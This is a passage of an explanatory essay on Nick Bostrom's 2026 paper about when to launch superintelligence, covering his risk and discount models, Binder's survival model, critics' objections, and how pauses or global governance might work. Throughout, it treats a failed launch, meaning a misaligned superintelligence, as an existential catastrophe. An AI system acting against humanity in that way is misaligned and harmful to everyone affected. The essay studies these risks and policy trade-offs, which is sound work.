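| People are moderately risk-averse | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. When only length of life counts, this favours a later launch, because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. In the choice between launching and never launching, discounting alone lowers the highest risk worth accepting from 97%, which assumes that distant years count as much as next year, to about 44%.

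If life would be better after launch, that favours launching earlier, since each year of waiting is a year without the improvement. It can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the improvement soon. But this effect of quality has a limit. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, it would be best to wait about three and a half years, because people would want the best chance of reaching it.

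Risk aversion makes the best launch date somewhat later, because a launch risks the years people value most to gain extra years that they value less. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, which suggests that they value the extra years less than the years they already expect to live. Bostrom models this with a standard curve from health economics.

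The best date also differs from person to person. It is earlier for someone with a terminal illness than for a healthy 20-year-old, who has more time to wait for a safer system. People with miserable lives have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom therefore argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, should want an earlier launch than someone who weights everyone equally, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier.

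The best launch date depends on who counts as worse off. Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer has little value. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It would make the best date significantly later, because the young could lose some of their first 70 years, while a longer life would do little for the old.

He rejects the view. He suspects that long lives seem less valuable mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that many old people want to go on living, but it can't show how much anyone would value their 900th year.

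### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom first assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. He then drops both assumptions by dividing the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence in this paper. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and deployment.

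Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, when the real system first exists. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. In Phase 2, they can test the real system under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail, and use its abilities to help with the research. But they will probably solve the easiest problems first, so progress should later slow down.

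In Bostrom's model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 16 months cut the risk roughly in half. Waiting often stops being worthwhile when the rate of progress drops, so many of the best pauses end with the first or second period, after 3.6 months or 1.3 years. These lengths follow from a schedule that he made up to illustrate the idea. More generally, a pause does most good when research is quickly making the system safer.

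Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. If AGI would otherwise take 20 years and a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best plan would be to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. People would get the benefits almost 19 years sooner and still have the most productive period of safety research. He summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it.

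The first half of that advice has a weakness. In the model, the only penalty for rushing through Phase 1 is losing the safety progress researchers would have made in the skipped years. Rushing would be less attractive if it also made developers careless or left governments unprepared.

How long Phase 1 will really last matters too. Bostrom considers scenarios in which AGI is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away.

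If AGI is close, the 0-year and 5-year scenarios apply. In those, the best pause lasts 3.6 months to 1.3 years at a 20% starting risk, and 1.3 to 4.1 years at 50%. Little of Phase 1 would be left to speed up, so the main decision would be whether to pause before deployment.

The best length of that pause depends on the death rate. AI systems slightly weaker than AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war, which would make waiting more dangerous. An effective treatment for ageing would make waiting safer. If the death rate before launch fell as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a successful launch, the best pause in one scenario with a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people also discounted the future less. A commenter complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is without superintelligence, even though he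 admits that it could delay the best date considerably. That's a fair criticism, because the case for hurrying is strongest if nothing else can save people from old age.

The earlier models also assume that the decision-maker knows the starting risk, which nobody does in practice. In Bostrom's last model, the starting risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and developers learn about it from tests. They run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails is equal to its current risk. A system with a 90% risk will therefore fail most of its tests. It is harder to tell a 20% risk from a 10% risk, because the system passes four times out of five at 20% and nine times out of ten at 10%.

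Developers who use such tests launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than choosing a date in advance. In a scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to about 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because developers no longer hold back systems that repeatedly pass. The overall gains are small, at most about 3.6% by the model's measure of welfare, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather weak tests. He also stresses that testing is only useful if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch after bad results.

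## Does the 2026 case for speed conflict with his earlier case for safety and governance?

The 2026 paper's case for short delays depends on counting every death during the wait as a harm of waiting. From the impersonal perspective, those deaths are still bad, but they barely change the size of humanity's future. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that another existential catastrophe happens before launch, which Bostrom judged in 2014 to be fairly low.

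### How long to wait when future generations count

In August 2026 the LessWrong copy of Bostrom's paper still described the impersonal analysis as future work. However, Bostrom cites a simple model that D. Binder published in 2021, which allows a rough comparison. Binder looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Suppose that in each year before launch there is a probability h of an existential catastrophe from some other cause, and that a successful launch removes this danger. Humanity's chance of survival is then

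e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

where t is the wait in years and p is the catastrophe probability at launch. If p falls at the steady rate r from Bostrom's model, survival is likeliest when p reaches h/(h + r). Until then, another year of research makes the launch safer by more than enough to make up for the danger of waiting.

In Bostrom's main example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If h is 0.1%, the best wait is about 38 years, when the risk is down to 0.9%. If h is 1%, the best wait is about 17 years, and the risk at launch is 8.7%. For existing people, Bostrom's formula gave a wait of 9.4 years and a risk of 18.6%.

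The two models are almost the same. If people could live forever after a successful launch, Bostrom's formula would become Binder's with h set at 2.5%. The gap between 9 and 38 years therefore comes almost entirely from the background hazard, which includes individual deaths from one perspective and only existential catastrophes from the other. The table shows the best wait from a starting risk of 50%.

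| What counts as the background hazard | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, 2.5% a year | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Existential catastrophe, 1% a year | 3 months | 17 years | 5.1 years |
| Existential catastrophe, 0.1% a year | 170 years | 38 years | 8.4 years |

Nobody knows the true value of h, and when safety progress is slow, whether to wait three months or 170 years depends on it. Caring about future generations therefore justifies a long delay only if the world is fairly safe in the meantime.

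If h is 0.1%, launching after 9.4 years gives humanity an 81% chance of survival in the main example, and launching after 38 years gives it 95%. That gain of 14 percentage points is huge by the standards of "Astronomical Waste", where one point was worth a delay of 10 million years. But the longer wait would be much worse for people alive now. In Bostrom's model, 61% of them would die before the launch instead of 21%, and their average remaining life expectancy would fall from about 910 years to 565.

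These numbers are only illustrations, and 38 years of steady progress on safety may be too optimistic. Bostrom expects progress to be fast once AGI exists and then to slow down. With his hypothetical schedule for that period and a 50% starting risk, Binder's rule gives a pause of 6.3 years if h is 1%, and between 65 and 80 years if h is 0.1%. When AGI is close, the best pauses Bostrom found for existing people at that starting risk lasted between 1.3 and 4.1 years.

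Bostrom also cites work from the impersonal perspective that favours speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it can already make things that could destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on protecting itself. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it increased the danger at first. This argument supports building superintelligence early only if superintelligence would do more to end the dangerous period than to make it worse.

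### What the critics say is missing

Haggstrom calls the sentence in which Bostrom sets the impersonal perspective aside "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing and answer any objection by saying he was only working out what one perspective implies. Haggstrom also holds Bostrom responsible for the order of his research, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he has analyzed the impersonal perspective.

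A commenter on LessWrong goes further, comparing the person-affecting perspective to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive. He adds that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's future for a faint hope of immortality. The comparison with a killer is unfair because the perspective counts the interests of eight billion people, not just one's own.

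The point about earlier generations is stronger. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch is worth the risk if it has about a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. Nobody in 1600 had a gamble that good, so the perspective gave alchemists no reason to risk the world. But if they had found one and had no way to make it safer, anyone who held this perspective would have had to favour taking it and given no weight to the loss of everyone born since 1600.

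Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the perspective all things considered, but that it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each ethical view gets seats according to how plausible it is and the members bargain over what to do. Its possible place there is a good reason to study the perspective separately, but we can't infer from that study alone what the parliament would decide.

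In the main example, with h at 0.1%, waiting about 20 years is an obvious compromise. It would give humanity a 92% chance of survival, achieving most of the improvement available from waiting 38 years. It would reduce existing people's life expectancy by about a tenth compared with launching after 9.4 years. A parliament with even a modest impersonal party might well choose something like this.

Bostrom also pointed out that philosophers often work out what a single view implies, and that several of his earlier papers did this for the impersonal perspective. This is true, but *Astronomical Waste* also had a section on existing people, and in 2014 he discussed both perspectives in the same chapter. The 2026 paper has no comparable section on future generations.

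Another objection is that existing people care about more than their own health and lifespan. Bostrom considers love for other people, but thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a later launch to benefit their grandchildren, and grandchildren an earlier one to benefit their grandparents. But as Haggstrom notes, this covers only people alive today. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. The same LessWrong commenter imagines that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives out a happy life, and is confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe.

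Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they aimed to benefit their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people today, and they leave large debts to their successors. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

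This is good evidence that people don't give future generations equal weight. But the critics' argument only requires giving them some weight, and even a small weight can greatly change the best time to launch. One commenter adjusted Bostrom's model by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the main example, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

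Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of people worldwide to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he has no survey to show it. The people who would die during a pause have not consented to that either. Still, most people think it is worse to impose a new danger on someone than to leave an old one in place, and Bostrom treats the two alike in his calculation.

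A commenter also predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration, without its assumptions. Bostrom called that plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message". In May 2026, Levy's WIRED interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, introduced the paper as a claim that a small chance of annihilation might be worth the risk. That summary leaves out whose interests Bostrom was counting, and it understates his result, because he also accepts some large risks.

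Haggstrom feared most that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) has since called for developers to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He writes that he nevertheless feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei would slow the approach to more powerful systems, whereas Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" would save most of the delay for the end.

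### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom's models assume that a decision-maker can choose the launch date. In practice nobody has that much control, and he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to secret projects or to less cooperative countries. If a government exempted national security from the pause, work might shift from companies to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

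He also worries that a pause could create an "overhang". Computer chips and algorithms might keep improving while developers were stopped from building more powerful AI systems. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly build something far more capable than any earlier system, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between.

A commenter on LessWrong calls most of this list straw men, and says that a pause in 2026 would hardly be too early. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also admits that even a failed campaign might have good effects, such as more money for safety research. And some of the problems depend on how a pause is designed. The global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would also cover computing infrastructure and research on algorithms, which would do much to prevent an overhang. But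 a broader ban needs more enforcement, which worsens some of the other problems Bostrom lists.

Bostrom compares three ways a pause might happen. He prefers that the leading developer use up its lead, taking extra precautions until a rival catches up. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But it may be too short, because he estimates that any developer's lead is only a few months. That might be enough for the 3.6-month pauses in his models, but not for those that last more than a year.

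A government moratorium could last longer. It could also produce useless bureaucracy or help officials use AI to seize power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium would be more likely to outlast its purpose if it grew out of a mass movement against AI than if experts introduced it for practical reasons. He thinks it might be better in theory for a government to allow deployment once a system met certain safety standards, but the standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

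An international ban without exemptions could prevent countries from moving AI development into their armed forces. But if it were strictly enforced everywhere, development could not continue anywhere, so a temporary ban could easily become permanent. Without strict enforcement, development would continue only in the countries that ignored the ban.

Bostrom is more hopeful about a limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they approached dangerous systems, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper, goes further and supports both a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

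### Global governance in 2019 and 2026

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that very strong policing and global governance would protect civilization from most dangerous inventions. In 2026 he warns that enforcing a pause could require "a strong control apparatus" and move the world towards totalitarianism. This is only partly a reversal. He had already warned in 2019 that surveillance could enable tyranny, and that permanently giving up technological development would be an existential catastrophe. The governance he described was meant to let development continue safely, and a fixed-term deal with inspectors fits that purpose well.

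In 2019 Bostrom wanted institutions in place before a dangerous technology came into view, because building them can take decades. His 2026 advice to move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down conflicts with this, because it leaves less time to build them. Yet a pause of more than a few months depends on someone being able to restrain the leader's rivals, unless the leader has a long lead.

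Binder's model helps explain why rivals might not restrain themselves. A government that fears losing a war faces a higher background hazard than humanity as a whole, so it gains more from launching early. If this hazard, h, is 1% for the government and 0.1% for humanity, the government would launch once the risk from launching fell to 8.7%, while humanity would do best to wait until it fell to 0.9%. Progress on safety could then backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would stop waiting and launch, although the risk would still be far too high for everyone else.

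Superintelligence might help solve coordination problems. Bostrom writes that an aligned system could help countries avoid war and defend against new biological weapons, much as he argued in 2003 that it could protect the world from nanotechnology. But this protection would arrive only after a successful launch, and institutions have to control what happens before then.

Good governance can also make a long pause more worthwhile. If it cut the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, the best wait in the main example would grow from 17 years to 38, and humanity's chance of survival would rise from 77% to 95%. If the enforcement system also created a 0.5% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, the total risk would be 0.6% a year, the best wait would be 21 years, and the chance of a good outcome would be 83%. A tyranny risk of more than 0.9% a year would make the system worse than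 having none. The case for a long, enforced pause depends on this risk, but Bostrom doesn't estimate it in either paper.

A strong international body might also keep postponing the launch. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The delays could also continue if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, much as in his 2014 example of endless voting. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but sees a greater danger if one dominant power or an international body controls the timing, which is the kind of power that was his main remedy for races in 2019.

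### What Bostrom has said since 2023

Bostrom publicly worried about too much caution well before the 2026 paper. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes a 2023 interview with the website UnHerd in which he spent about four-fifths of the time on existential risk. He then said it was unlikely but possible that people would become so afraid of AI that they never built AGI, which would be a tragedy. The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the interview with "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist." But Bostrom's concern followed from what he had written in 2019 about permanent stagnation, and it is a reason to build AGI eventually, even from the impersonal perspective, but not a reason to build it soon.

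By 2025 he also thought AGI was getting closer. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes him telling the *London Standard* that "it's all happening now" and that the world seemed to be on track towards AGI. This matters most to someone who cares about existing people, because the better their chance of living to see the benefits, the more they lose from delay. In 2003 he had argued only that they had at least a small chance. Haggstrom noticed hints of the case for speed in an interview Bostrom gave to Jonas von Essen in October 2025.

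When Levy asked in May 2026 what had changed to make him more optimistic, Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist". On Joe Rogan's podcast in July, he returned to the question of a pause. According to Shortform's summary, *#2525*, he thought a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could make it vastly safer, but he doubted that developers would manage one voluntarily, given commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China.
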